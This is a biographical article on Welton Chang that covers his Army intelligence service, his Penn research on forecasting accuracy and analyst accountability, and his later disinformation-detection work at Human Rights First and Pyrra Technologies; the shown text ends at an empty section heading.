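# Welton Chang: career from Army intelligence and forecasting research to Pyrra Technologies

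## Who is Welton Chang, and what is known of the years in military intelligence?

Welton Chang is a former US Army officer and intelligence analyst who became a research psychologist and then a technology executive. In 2021 he co-founded Pyrra Technologies, whose software searches lightly moderated social media for threats. His job as an analyst was to judge what was happening or likely to happen, using incomplete secret and public information, for people who had to make decisions. He then studied how well people forecast political events, and later built systems that look for dangerous content automatically. These subjects usually belong to different professions, but all require picking out real threats from a lot of irrelevant information, and both missed threats and false alarms can do harm.

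| Date | Stage |
|---|---|
| 2005 | Bachelor's degree, Dartmouth College (government, Asian and Middle Eastern studies) |
| 2005–2014 | US Army and Defense Intelligence Agency |
| 2013 | Master's degree in security studies, Georgetown University |
| 2015 | Master's degree in psychology, University of Pennsylvania |
| 2017 | Doctorate in psychology, University of Pennsylvania |
| After the doctorate | Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, working on the detection of online propaganda |
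| By January 2021 | First chief technology officer of Human Rights First, an American advocacy group |
| 2021 | Co-founder and chief executive of Pyrra |
| April 2025 | AlertMedia, an emergency-communications company, buys Pyrra |

The dates of the graduate degrees come from *Welton Chang ’05*, a short profile in Chang's own words in Dartmouth Alumni Magazine. In it, Chang recalls that a fellow student, Mike Breen, encouraged him to join ROTC, which trains American university students as military officers, by telling him how much fun it was to jump out of an airplane. In 2007 Chang was jumping out of an airplane and wondering why Breen had thought he would enjoy it. Breen later became head of Human Rights First and recruited Chang again.

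### Service in Iraq and South Korea

The most exact summary of Chang's service is in a profile from the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. According to the profile, he was a Defense Department analyst and Army officer from 2005 to 2014, and spent 21 months in Iraq and a year in South Korea. On NeedleStack, a podcast for online investigators, Chang said he served two tours in Iraq and went overseas with both the Army and the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence agency.

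Chang (2015) wrote about the longer tour in *Don’t Let Foreign Interpreters Who Supported Troops Get Left Behind*, an opinion article for a military news site, recounting that his unit spent 15 months in Iraq at the height of the surge, the reinforcement of American troops that President George W. Bush ordered in 2007. By the autumn of 2009 Chang was a captain with an office at Fort Bragg, the Army base in North Carolina. If the 21 months cover both tours, the other lasted about six months. That was probably the tour with the DIA, since Chang wrote of the 15 months as a soldier serving with other soldiers, but no source gives dates for it or for the year in South Korea.

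The article is about the special immigrant visa programme. Chang's unit employed eight Iraqi interpreters, and one of them, "Mike", received numerous death threats. Two senior officers and half a dozen other people spent 18 months helping Mike's application through the programme before he reached Tennessee. A second interpreter, "Yousif", belonged to the Yazidis, a religious minority that the Islamic State set out to exterminate. Yousif applied in early 2013, fled Mount Sinjar with his family the following year, and was living in a tent in southern Turkey when he learned in May 2015 that he would get an interview. Chang wrote that 1,800 Iraqis and 6,000 Afghans were then in the backlog, and asked the government to clear it within six months. The article establishes Chang's rank, the length of his tour and that he worked closely with interpreters, but not what his daily duties were.

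Chang published six more articles on policy and the psychology of war on the same site while he was a doctoral student, the last in April 2016, according to Task & Purpose's *Welton Chang*. In one, he asked how veterans should bear the loss of cities they had fought for. In another, he offered psychological reasons for many people's anger at Bowe Bergdahl, the soldier who walked off a base in Afghanistan and was captured by the Taliban. Chang also wrote that the United States needed a political solution for Syria before it sent troops, that the Pentagon should care more about the efficiency of its cyber staff than about their number, and, some months later, that it should seriously consider an independent cyber force. In the article closest to his academic work, published in October 2015, he argued that failing to act when the odds are good can do as much harm as acting when they are bad.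 This applied the intelligence analyst's problem of misses and false alarms to the use of force.

None of Chang's biographies names his unit, his region of Iraq or the subjects he analysed, so his jobs are easier to describe in general than in detail. Some of that is ordinary discretion, because much of the work is secret. In an Army battalion, a unit of several hundred soldiers, the intelligence officer, or S2, tells the commander where the enemy is, what it can do and what it will probably do next, and directs the collection of information to fill the gaps. A U.S. Army biography of another officer, Major Truong Quoc Tran, shows a typical sequence of posts: S2 of a battalion in Iraq's Diyala Province, S2 of an infantry battalion at home, then command of a military intelligence company. The work of a DIA analyst is slower and usually further from the fighting. Analysts compare intercepted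 messages, agents' reports, satellite images and open publications, and write assessments of foreign forces for commanders and Pentagon officials. Both jobs require judgments under uncertainty, typically with too little time to examine everything relevant thoroughly.

### The reliability of the biographies

There are fewer independent sources on Chang than pages about him. *Welton Chang '05*, from Dartmouth's Rockefeller Center, and *Dr. Welton Chang*, from American Resilience Project, match almost word for word, and the podcast's episode notes contain the same paragraph. Chang or his company presumably supplied the text, and the three copies don't corroborate one another.

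An older text from Chang's student years allows a partial check of the newer paragraph. American Resilience Project's *Welton Chang* lists nine years of service "as a DOD analyst and U.S. Army officer", and Task & Purpose lists the same 21 months in Iraq and year in South Korea. The newer paragraph describes "nearly a decade as an intelligence officer" at the DIA and in the Army. The two versions are compatible, but only the newer one describes Chang's Army posts as intelligence posts, and it adds no detail that anyone could check. Outside the biographies, a prize-winning essay on intelligence forecasting published by the U.S. Naval Institute uses a similar label, quoting Chang as a "defense analyst".

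Sources describe the doctorate differently. The alumni magazine gives the field as psychology, the American Resilience Project gives it as political psychology, and Chang called it a PhD "essentially in data science" on NeedleStack. Psychology is correct. Chang told the alumni magazine that his dissertation dealt with how people perceive accountability systems, which matches the subject and year of a University of Pennsylvania thesis, *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017). The university lists the thesis under its psychology graduate group, with the political psychologist Philip Tetlock as adviser. "Political psychology" is a fair description of the subject. "Data science" fits at most the statistical side of the training, and Chang used the phrase on a podcast while explaining a machine-learning product. His exact words are also uncertain, because the transcript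 contains errors such as "Applied Business Lab" for the Applied Physics Laboratory.

The outline of Chang's career is probably accurate. The dates, places and total length of service are the same in texts written years apart, and the degrees fit what the universities teach. No public evidence shows whether Chang's intelligence work was good or influential.

### The failed estimate and the tournament that followed

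The research that Chang joined at Penn grew out of an intelligence failure about Iraq, where he had served. In 2002 US intelligence agencies stated with high confidence that Iraq possessed weapons of mass destruction, and the government's case for invading in 2003 depended on that judgment. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) opens its account of the Penn research with this episode and with the finding of a bipartisan commission in 2005 that there had been no such weapons and that the pre-war intelligence was "dead wrong".

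Agencies also get into trouble for warning too little, as they did after the attacks of September 11, 2001, so having analysts sound less sure would not solve the problem. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, used the term "accountability ping-pong" for the way critics blame agencies for a miss, then for a false alarm. Each round of blame rewards symbolic gestures more than real reform, and an agency that only tries to avoid repeating its last mistake makes the opposite mistake more likely. Tetlock and his Penn colleague Barbara Mellers wanted rival politicians to agree on open measures of accuracy, so that neither side could dismiss an estimate as politicised.

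There was little data for such measures. Analysts routinely make probabilistic forecasts, but in secret, and in a 2011 report the National Academy of Sciences urged the agencies to track the accuracy of those forecasts systematically. The existing research was discouraging. In a long study that Tetlock published in 2005, professionals estimated the chances of political events up to five years ahead, such as a coup against Mikhail Gorbachev or a peaceful end to apartheid, and often struggled to beat simple statistical models or even chance.

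The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research arm of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, funded the forecasting tournament. Chang and colleagues describe IARPA's creation as part of the response to the Iraq failure. In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) present the tournament as IARPA's response to the National Academy report. However, IARPA announced the programme in June 2010, before the report came out, so the report could have strengthened the case for the tournament but could not have prompted it.

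In a forecasting tournament, people give probabilities for future events and are scored once the outcomes are clear. Five university-based teams competed in IARPA's tournament to submit the most accurate daily probabilities. The Penn team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited volunteers through professional societies, alumni associations, blogs and word of mouth, and ran four rounds of roughly nine months between September 2011 and May 2015. Each year the volunteers chose which to answer from 100 to 150 questions that intelligence agencies considered relevant to national security, such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a certain date. Mellers and colleagues report that their team beat the other four in each of the first two years. Chang left government service in 2014, so he probably arrived at Penn late in the tournament, though in time to lead the 2016 analysis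 of whether short training makes forecasters more accurate.

### The Brier score

The tournament used the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. The score is the sum of the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and the actual results, counting the outcome that happened as 1 and every other outcome as 0. In the version that the Penn team used, scores range from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for the worst possible one.

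Suppose a forecaster gives a 0.25 probability that a government will fall by June, and therefore 0.75 that it will survive. If it survives, the score is (0.25 − 0)² + (0.75 − 1)² = 0.0625 + 0.0625 = 0.125. If it falls, the score is (0.25 − 1)² + (0.75 − 0)² = 0.5625 + 0.5625 = 1.125. Someone who always answers 0.5 scores 0.5 whatever happens. Squaring penalizes confident errors heavily, so an analyst who had put 0.9 on Iraq having the weapons would have scored 1.62. A tournament needs many questions because a single score cannot separate bad judgment from bad luck, since events with a probability of 0.1 happen about one time in ten.

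The rule is also what statisticians call "strictly proper", which means that forecasters get their best expected score only by reporting what they really believe. If a forecaster believes an event has probability *p* and reports *f*, the expected score on a two-outcome question is 2[(*f* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)]. The report affects only the first term, which is smallest when *f* equals *p*. For a true belief of 0.25, an honest report has an expected score of 0.375. Shading the number down to 0 to sound decisive, or up to 0.5 to sound cautious, raises the expected score to 0.5. The ping-pong that Tetlock and Mellers complained of rewards this shading, first in one direction and then in the other.

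Forecasters in the Penn research could revise their numbers as news came in, so Chang and colleagues averaged each person's score over all the days a question was open, carrying each forecast forward until the person changed it. If someone gave an event a probability of 0.25 for the first half of that period and 0.75 for the second half, and the event then happened, the scores for the two halves would be 1.125 and 0.125, for an average of 0.625. People also picked their own questions, so a low raw score might only mean that they had picked easy ones. The team therefore compared each person's score on a question with the mean score of everyone who had answered it, and used those differences to compare forecasters.

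## What did Chang's research at Penn find about forecasting and intelligence analysis?

In Chang's research at Penn, less than an hour of training made people's forecasts of political events 6 to 12% more accurate, and forecasters judged by their results did slightly better than those judged by their methods. Chang also criticised the techniques that intelligence agencies teach analysts to help them avoid bias, partly because hardly anyone had tested them.

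The tournament that supplied the data began while Chang was still in government, and the Penn team already used the first version of the training in the first season. He was the lead author of two later analyses, one of all four seasons and one of an experiment in the last season. Tetlock's CV (*Philip Tetlock Jan2020 CV*, 2020) also lists Chang fifth among nine authors on a paper about why some forecasting teams do better than others.

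### Training forecasters in under an hour

For the training study, Chang and colleagues compared volunteers whom the team had randomly assigned to either a short course or a control group that took no course. Because random assignment leaves only chance differences between the groups at the start, the training is the most likely cause of a later difference in accuracy. Nearly all volunteers who returned for another season stayed in the same group. Volunteers received gift certificates worth up to $250 for answering enough questions, regardless of accuracy. They were not representative of the public, since in the last two seasons about 83% were men and 67% reported some graduate education.

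The first season had two courses. One taught people to use probability, including by averaging several estimates and looking for statistical models. The other taught them to imagine best and worst cases and to challenge their own assumptions, much as intelligence agencies were already teaching their analysts. The team merged the courses for the second season and added lessons from political science in the third, which produced a list of ten principles with the acronym CHAMPS KNOW.

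| Letter | Principle | What the forecaster does |
|---|---|---|
| C | Comparison classes | Finds similar past cases and starts from how often the event happened in them |
| H | Hunt for the right information | Looks for useful evidence |
| A | Adjust and update | Revises the forecast as news arrives and time passes |
| M | Mathematical and statistical models | Looks for formal models of past patterns |
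| P | Post-mortem analysis | Reviews old forecasts, good and bad |
| S | Select | Chooses suitable questions (third season) or decides how much effort each one deserves (fourth season) |
| K | Know the power players | Works out what leaders want and what they are able to do |
| N | Norms and protocols | Checks the laws and rules that institutions follow |
| O | Other perspectives | Considers pressure from below, such as populist movements |
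| W | Wildcards | Allows for accidents and surprises |

Chang and colleagues use Iraq's supposed weapons to illustrate comparison classes, the groups of similar cases from which an analyst takes a starting probability. By their count, 26 of the world's 194 countries (about 13%) had nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, as did 3 of 18 countries in the Middle East (about 17%). An analyst who started from 17% would have needed strong evidence to become nearly certain that Iraq had them. The choice of class is open to dispute, though, because Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s, and a class limited to countries that had used such weapons would probably give a much higher starting figure.

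Trained forecasters did better in every season. The scores below are mean Brier scores, so lower is better.

| Season | Control group | Trained group | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011–12 | 0.42 (152 people) | Probability course: 0.38 (119 people) | 10% |
| | | Scenario course: 0.38 (113 people) | 11% |
| 2012–13 | 0.39 (194 people) | 0.34 (205 people) | 12% |
| 2013–14 | 0.34 (116 people) | 0.32 (97 people) | 6% |
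| 2014–15 | 0.38 (131 people) | 0.35 (102 people) | 7% |

Chang and colleagues give the range as 6 to 11% in their abstract, but their figure for the second season is 12%. Even that largest gain is modest. On a yes-or-no question, someone who always gave a probability of 0.56 to the outcome that happened would score about 0.39, and someone who always gave it 0.59 would score about 0.34. Still, this is a good result for less than an hour of training, and the trained forecasters were more accurate at both the beginning and the end of each season. The gains were smaller in the two seasons with the full CHAMPS KNOW course, but the people and the questions also changed, so the longer list was not necessarily worse.

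The main weakness is that the analysis includes only forecasters who attempted more than 30 questions in a season. Chang and colleagues reasoned that the others had probably not taken the task seriously, and the team neither paid them nor invited them back. But excluding people after random assignment can make the groups less comparable. If the course led some weaker forecasters to give up, the remaining trained group would look better even if nobody had learned anything.

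Comparing newcomers with returning volunteers gives a partial check, because the returners had already passed the filter at least once. Among newcomers, the gain from training was 10% in the second season, 3% in the third and 7% in the fourth, and none of these gains was statistically significant. Among returners, it was 13% in the second season and 9% in the third, and both gains were significant. Selective dropout would produce this pattern, but so would a course that helps people more the second time, and some of the newcomer groups were small. In the first season, when everyone was a newcomer, the gain was about 10% and clearly significant. Training probably helped, though perhaps by somewhat less than the headline figures.

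It is less clear how the training helped. Trained forecasters made no more forecasts in total than the control group, but they returned to the same question more often. They made 1.58 forecasts per question against the control group's 1.35 in the first season, and 4.27 against 1.90 in the third. People who updated more were also more accurate, so some of the benefit may have come from getting people to keep revising rather than from better reasoning about probability. Chang and colleagues write that the data supported this explanation in three of the four seasons, but the effect was significant in only two in their statistical test.

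In the last season, the team also asked trained forecasters to tick the principles behind each of their explanations. Their forecasts had an average score of 0.17 when the explanation cited comparison classes and 0.37 when it cited no principle (lower is better). Citing the political principles was not associated with better forecasts, even after Chang and colleagues excluded "other perspectives", which was associated with worse ones.

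These are only correlations. Everyone in the trained group learned all ten principles, so the study cannot show the effect of leaving one out. Better forecasters may simply like comparison classes, or people may cite them mostly when a good one is easy to find. Chang and colleagues make a similar point about post-mortems, which had the worst average score, 1.04, probably because people review a forecast after it has gone wrong. Citing principles was not associated with greater accuracy in general: explanations that cited at least one averaged 0.42, slightly worse than those that cited none. The analysis also treated the explanations as independent, although many came from the same people, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

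Training, cognitive ability, motivation and frequency of updating together explained only 10 to 20% of the variation in accuracy between forecasters. Among the personal traits, numeracy and a tendency to check an intuitive answer before giving it best predicted accuracy, while perseverance did not help.

### Judging forecasters by results or by methods

An organisation can hold its analysts accountable for being right (outcome accountability) or for working in the right way (process accountability). Most earlier researchers preferred process accountability because they worried that people who must answer for results become anxious, think less carefully and stick to failing decisions. But most of their evidence came from single laboratory sessions, on tasks where the experimenters knew the correct answers in advance and luck played little part.

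Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, tested the question over ten months of the tournament, from August 2014 to June 2015. The 1,850 volunteers could answer up to 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. About two thirds worked in teams and the others alone. After 90 minutes of training in CHAMPS KNOW, the researchers randomly assigned them to one of three systems:

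- Under outcome accountability, only accuracy counted, and forecasters received their Brier scores as questions closed.
- Under process accountability, forecasters received a monthly score out of 100 that ignored accuracy. Half of it came from measures of diligence, such as how often they updated and how many links they put in their explanations. The other half came from ratings by other forecasters, who judged how useful the explanations were and how well they applied the training.
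- Under the hybrid system, accuracy and process counted equally.

The researchers then averaged the forecasts within each group and scored the averages. Outcome accountability scored best, at 0.28, followed by the hybrid at 0.30 and process accountability at 0.33. Outcome beat process by 0.23 standard deviations, which psychologists usually call a small effect, and the hybrid beat process by 0.15. The differences were even smaller when forecasters were scored individually. The typical process-accountable forecaster was 0.018 worse on the Brier scale than the typical outcome-accountable one, and a second measure of error showed no reliable difference. The outcome group did better mainly on questions that appeared later in the season, as one would expect if its members were learning from their results.

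A control group without any accountability did much worse, at 0.41, a gap of 0.49 standard deviations from a comparable outcome-accountable group. However, the researchers recruited the control group separately, mostly through press coverage, rather than assigning people to it at random, and gave them no training or feedback. People who never see their scores can't learn from them, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of accountability from the effect of feedback.

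To check whether training could explain the gap, Chang and colleagues compared trained and untrained forecasters who were all accountable for outcomes. The averaged forecasts scored 0.28 with training and 0.27 without it, not a significant difference. Training is therefore an unlikely explanation, but this result seems to conflict with the 2016 study, which suggested that training helps. The discrepancy is probably due to averaging, which cancels out individual errors in opposite directions, so training can help individuals while barely improving the crowd's average. If so, an agency that already pools its analysts' forecasts would gain less from training than the 2016 figures suggest.

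The experiment may also have used a weak form of process accountability. Forecasters did not know exactly which behaviours counted towards their score, and they waited a month for each score. Among those working alone, 78% of the process group stayed to the end, compared with 86% of the outcome group, and this difference in dropout could have shifted the comparison in either direction. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that a critic could always blame such a result on the design of one of the systems, and that they had only one chance to design them.

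Process accountability did have one clear advantage in persuading other people. Explanations by process-accountable forecasters led readers to change their forecasts 10.6% of the time, compared with 9.9% for the hybrid group and 8.2% for the outcome group. These changes improved accuracy 85% of the time, and the average improvement was about the same whichever group had written the explanation. Persuasiveness matters to an intelligence agency because its analysts have to convince other people as well as make accurate judgments.

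Chang's dissertation from the same year, *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability*, reported less encouraging results. According to its abstract, accountability generally did not improve judgment on politically charged tasks or on tasks with a large element of chance. It sometimes made judgment worse, although certain kinds of accountability helped in some settings.

The two works can mostly be reconciled. The tournament's conditions were unusually favourable to accountability, with clear questions, frequent scores and ten months to learn from them. On a politically charged task, people may want a particular answer to be true, and having to justify themselves may only make them argue harder for it. The explanation is imperfect because the dissertation counts world politics among the settings dominated by chance. But the article's evidence that accountability is better than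 no accountability comes from the poorly matched control group. Its randomised evidence shows only that one kind of accountability worked slightly better than another, which is consistent with the dissertation.

### The case against structured analytic techniques

Intelligence agencies try to improve judgment mainly through structured analytic techniques, which are step-by-step methods such as listing assumptions or rival hypotheses. After September 11 and the Iraq intelligence failure, Congress required the agencies to do alternative analyses, and under a 2007 directive, analysts were to use structured techniques routinely. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2008) describes the basic techniques the agency taught in its foundation courses while Chang worked in government.

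The best-known technique is the analysis of competing hypotheses. As the National Academies explain, the analyst draws a grid with a row for each piece of evidence and a column for each hypothesis, then tallies which evidence fits each hypothesis. The hypotheses might be that Iraq has banned weapons or that it is bluffing to frighten its neighbours. Obstruction of weapons inspectors fits both, so it gives little reason to prefer either. Without a grid, people tend to count such evidence in favour of whatever they already believe.

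*Rethinking the Training of Intelligence Analysts* (2016), by Chang and Tetlock, addressed how analysts are taught. *Restructuring Structured Analytic Techniques in Intelligence* (2018), by Chang, Elissabeth Berdini, David Mandel and Tetlock, criticised the techniques themselves and argued that correcting one bias can cause its opposite. A warning against overconfidence helps only analysts who are overconfident. An analyst who gives a probability of 0.8 to events that happen 90% of the time is underconfident, with an expected Brier score of 0.20. If training in caution lowers those forecasts to 0.7, the expected score worsens to 0.26.

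Mandel and Alan Barnes examined more than 2,000 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts and found them underconfident. An agency that learned from Iraq only to be more cautious could make such analysts even more underconfident. Tetlock and Mellers had described this swing from one mistake to its opposite in 2011.

The 2018 article also questioned the habit of breaking a problem into parts. Each part calls for a separate judgment, and two analysts, or the same analyst on two days, may judge it differently. This could increase or reduce random error in the final estimate, depending on how the analyst combines the parts, and nobody had tested which effect the actual techniques have. If an analyst multiplies four probabilities, each with an independent random error of about 10%, the product will typically be off by about 20%. If the analyst instead averages four such estimates of the same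 quantity, the typical error falls to about 5%.

Such tests were rare. RAND researchers Artner, Girven and Bruce (2017) found in *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* that the techniques had received little systematic evaluation. They proposed regular reviews of how often analysts use the techniques and whether doing so helps them meet the agencies' quality standards. Such reviews would be useful, but an analysis can meet those standards and still be wrong.

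Defenders of the techniques put less weight on accuracy. Gustafson, in *Structured intelligence analysis for the modern military*, argues that the techniques are valuable mainly because they make reasoning clearer and easier to defend, even if they improve accuracy only modestly. A structured assessment leaves a record that colleagues can review and revise as events develop, and analysts need that kind of feedback to improve. The accountability experiment gives this argument some support, since people who had to explain their reasoning wrote more persuasive explanations. Gustafson also argues that the discipline of a structured method reduces the risk of catastrophic misjudgment, but this is much harder to test because catastrophes are rare.

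Experiments have mostly found that the analysis of competing hypotheses does not improve accuracy. Mandel and two colleagues asked British intelligence analysts to assign probabilities to several hypotheses. Analysts who used the technique did no better than those who did not, and sometimes did worse. Rescaling the analysts' probabilities afterwards so that they added up to 1 helped much more. For example, if an analyst puts the chance of an attack at 0.3 and the chance of no attack at 0.5, rescaling changes these to 0.375 and 0.625. The researchers also improved accuracy by averaging the analysts' answers and giving more weight to those whose probabilities were consistent. Mandel had also criticized the techniques, so replication by other researchers would be especially valuable.

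In Chang's own training study, however, the first season's scenario course closely resembled the agencies' existing training and improved accuracy by 11%, as much as the course in probability. Some teaching of this kind can evidently work, at least for volunteers answering questions with clear answers. The evidence is so far stronger against particular techniques, and against adopting techniques without testing them, than against structured thinking in general. In *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*, Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro (2026) propose bringing forecasting methods and structured techniques closer together.

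## What did Chang do about disinformation at Johns Hopkins and Human Rights First?

After finishing his doctorate in 2017, Chang led teams at Johns Hopkins that built systems to detect foreign interference on social media. He then became the first chief technology officer of Human Rights First, where his staff built Extremist Explorer, the prototype of Pyrra's software. Almost nothing about the Johns Hopkins systems is public. Human Rights First described its tools in more detail but gave no accuracy figures.

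Chang said on NeedleStack that he turned to disinformation because everybody was talking about it and its effects on the 2016 election when he graduated, and applying his new skills to the problem seemed a good way to go on serving. He described these as essentially data-science skills, and the statistics would have carried over easily. But tournament questions in the Penn research had clear answers by a fixed date, which work on propaganda usually lacks. Nobody may ever confirm that a foreign government ran a particular account, so it is much harder to find out how often a detector is right.

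### The Applied Physics Laboratory

Johns Hopkins University runs the Applied Physics Laboratory, a research centre in Maryland that works mainly for the US government. Chang said on the podcast that he led several teams and projects there, all for the government. He appears to have published no technical paper on this work, and there is no public record of which agencies used the systems, which platforms they covered or how well they worked.

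The Atlantic Council profile, which dates from Chang's time at the laboratory, is even vaguer. It lists "a range of technical topics" for sponsors in the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, and does not mention disinformation. His other research at the time was still about training, accountability and better reasoning, including the 2018 criticism of structured analytic techniques. The laboratory publishes some work on propaganda, such as Stockton's *Defeating Coercive Information Operations in Future Crises* (2021), but Chang did not write it, and it came out after he had left.

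### The Innovation Lab and its tools

Chang described his job at Human Rights First to Dartmouth Alumni Magazine as a hybrid. He was responsible for the technology the organisation developed, as a chief product officer would be at a startup, and for its information security. He founded its Innovation Lab, which a Human Rights First slide deck dates to 2019, so he had probably arrived by then. The lab asked lawyers, activists and investigators what tools they needed, and its engineers built them with help from outside partners such as the Lambda School, which taught programming.

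Human Rights First described its early projects in *Hold Human Rights Abusers Accountable* (2021) and *Asylum Case Analyzer* (2021), and listed others on a later page, *Innovation Lab*.

| Tool | What it does | Users and purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Extremist Explorer | Collects posts and flags violent hate speech | Researchers and journalists who study extremists |
| Digital Shield | Applies the same technology to harassment and threats | Human rights defenders who need to protect themselves (in development in March 2021) |
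| Use-of-force tracker | Finds police incidents on social media with AI, for a person to approve | Journalists, researchers and the public (in development in March 2021) |
| SurvAI | Detects and categorises violence in video | Investigators of the Capitol attack and of force against protesters at Lafayette Square, beside the White House |
| RadiTube | Analyses what YouTube channels say and maps who spreads it | Journalists and researchers who track misinformation |
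| Asylum Case Analyzer | Looks in old case files for arguments that worked with particular judges | The organisation's own asylum lawyers (in development in March 2021) |
| COVID-19 database | Maps cases and testing in immigration detention centres | Anyone following the spread of the disease among detainees |

A student group, the Harvard College Data Analytics Group, tracked the detention-centre cases. Chang told the alumni magazine that the organisation's lawyers had also secured the release of five detained clients, though he did not say that the data helped.

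It is hard to tell how much most of these tools were used. In January 2022 Human Rights First wrote that the Anti-Defamation League, the Southern Poverty Law Center, NPR and dozens of others used its tools, but did not say which organisation used which. A month earlier its chief executive, Mike Breen, had called Pyrra the first tool the lab had launched, so the others were presumably still prototypes. SurvAI was still in pre-release after Chang left to run Pyrra.

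Extremist Explorer gathered posts from small platforms and forums as well as Twitter and Reddit. Besides the hate-speech detector, it had a database, facial recognition and a link to Spiderfoot, a program that automatically gathers public information about a person or website. An investigator could therefore start with a threatening post and try to identify its author.

The lab was also teaching people to avoid this kind of search. It published short guides in English and Mandarin to help activists in Hong Kong erase their digital history and evade surveillance, after a 2020 national security law made old posts dangerous there. When the Taliban took Kabul in August 2021, Human Rights First issued similar guides for Afghans. Rina Chandran, a reporter for the Thomson Reuters Foundation, wrote that the guides advised people to evade facial recognition by looking down, covering their faces or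 wearing many layers of makeup. Fingerprint and iris scans were much harder to evade. Chang told Chandran that the Taliban could use the captured biometric databases to deny people jobs or, at worst, to hunt down anyone who had worked for the former government. He said the people who designed and handed over the system had probably not planned enough for misuse.

That criticism applies to Extremist Explorer too, since a tool that can identify violent extremists can also identify their opponents. Human Rights First limited the risk by making researchers and journalists apply for access, but its public description of the tool included no rules on what they could do with a match. Chang told the alumni magazine that companies should do more to keep their products out of the wrong hands, and that he did not accept the argument that technology is "just a tool".

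### Measuring, labelling and filtering

Chang made his first proposals from this period in *Three Ways to Clean Up the Toxic Minefields of Social Media* (Defense One, 2020), written with Doowan Lee, who taught at the University of San Francisco, and P. W. Singer of the think tank New America. They argued that platforms make money from clicks, and that hateful falsehoods attract clicks. Users want to see less of this content, but they don't want companies to decide what is true, and they like the idea of the government deciding even less. The three proposals therefore don't require platforms to remove anything.

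To show the scale of the problem, the three authors estimated that 0.5 to 1.5% of all tweets on a given day were violent or hate speech. Two months later, Human Rights First's *Push the Fringe to the Fringe* (2020) gave the same range for American traffic only. Neither article reports the detector's error rate, which matters a great deal when such tweets are this rare. Suppose 0.5% of tweets are hateful, and a detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag about 1.4% of all tweets, nearly three times the true figure, and more than two thirds of the flagged tweets would be harmless.

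The first proposal was that platforms should publish externally verifiable measures of their progress against disinformation and hate. Companies already reported how many posts and accounts they took down, but they did so irregularly, and nobody could compare the figures, even between two platforms with the same owner. The number of takedowns is also a poor measure because it can rise when hate speech increases or when enforcement improves. The percentage of hateful posts among those people see would be more informative, but someone would first have to define "hateful", and users disagree about who should.

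Second, every account would carry a marker showing how much of its activity is automated, and trending topics would carry a similar one. Chang and his coauthors thought newer tools made this relatively easy. But automated accounts aren't necessarily deceptive, since a weather service may post automatically, and a paid troll who types every post by hand would look authentic. The marker would work best against crude networks of bots, and operators could respond by hiring more people.

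The last proposal was an optional filter that would let users remove trending conversations driven heavily by automation. Making it optional avoids most of the free-speech objection, since nobody loses the right to post, but it also limits the benefit, because people who enjoy a conspiracy theory are unlikely to switch the filter on. The paper acknowledged that the measures would not end the problem. They were intended to make manipulation take more effort.

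The article does not explain why companies would act voluntarily. It blames a business model that rewards manipulation, and it expects little from Congress, which leaves pressure from users and advertisers as the only incentive.

### Deplatforming

Chang called for further measures after a mob attacked the US Capitol on January 6, 2021, to stop Congress from confirming Donald Trump's election defeat. In *We Can't Have Unity Without the Truth About January 6th*, Chang (2021) summed them up as "Deplatform, decelerate, delay". He proposed that platforms remove clear disinformation and violent or hateful speech after fair warning to the people responsible, slow the spread of borderline content, and hold posts that may be hateful for a few minutes before publishing them, so that the person posting can cool down.

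Chang wrote that he knew from the technology at Human Rights First that software could detect such content at scale and with high accuracy, but he gave no figures. He also wrote in the article that Facebook's own research had found "billions and billions" of hate speech posts per day, a number that is almost certainly wrong. He later guessed on NeedleStack that Facebook users write about a billion posts of any kind in 12 hours, and if both figures were right, nearly everything on Facebook would be hate speech.

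*Push the Fringe to the Fringe*, the organisation's blog post of November 2020, makes the fuller argument for removing people. It argues that casual users see less extremism once its loudest voices have gone, and that those voices lose followers each time they move. Extremists also enjoy provoking opponents, it says, which is difficult on a site where everybody agrees. The post cites Reddit's 2018 ban on a large QAnon forum, after which followers of that conspiracy theory mostly did not return to Reddit. However, they moved to Twitter and Facebook, so the example also shows how little one company can achieve alone.

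Human Rights First responded to the objection that bans violate free speech by saying that extremists keep their constitutional right to speak but have no right to a giant audience. That is correct under American law, which restricts the government and not private companies, but it does not address the worry that a few companies then decide who gets an audience. A writer for the Social Science Research Council pointed out that nothing could stop Elon Musk from overturning Twitter's policies after buying it. Bans can also provoke governments. *The Delights and the Dangers of Deplatforming Extremists*, published in The Conversationalist, gives the example of Nigeria, which blocked Twitter after the company removed a threatening tweet by the country's president. Nigerian businesses suffered, and people who got around the block risked prosecution.

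The practical objection to bans is that banned users gather somewhere worse. The blog post dismissed Parler, a lightly moderated rival to Twitter, as a minor site with little to offer extremists. Before the Capitol attack six weeks later, people called for violence on Parler and other sites. The Carnegie Endowment (2021) doubted that such platforms could survive financially without mass audiences, but noted that cable television and other mainstream coverage gave far-right narratives free promotion.

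Chang himself gave some evidence for this objection. He told ProPublica in 2022 that stricter moderation had driven many users to small sites, where false stories gain strength and eventually "jump hosts" to the large platforms. He added that moderation on Twitter still made it harder for the stories to spread there. Bans may shrink the audience for extremism while making the people who remain harder to watch. They also created the market for Chang's company, which monitors the sites that banned users move to.

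His other recommendations in 2021 were more cautious. He wanted funders to reward collaboration between researchers, and specialists in disinformation to work with specialists in hate, because the same communities thrive on both. He warned researchers to be careful about which government agencies they shared findings with, since police officers, soldiers and political appointees had been in the mob. He pointed to the PACT Act, a bipartisan bill that would make companies disclose their moderation policies. He also mentioned proposals to change Section 230, the law that protects platforms from most liability for what users post, but asked only for a good-faith debate about them.

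### January 6 and the separate company

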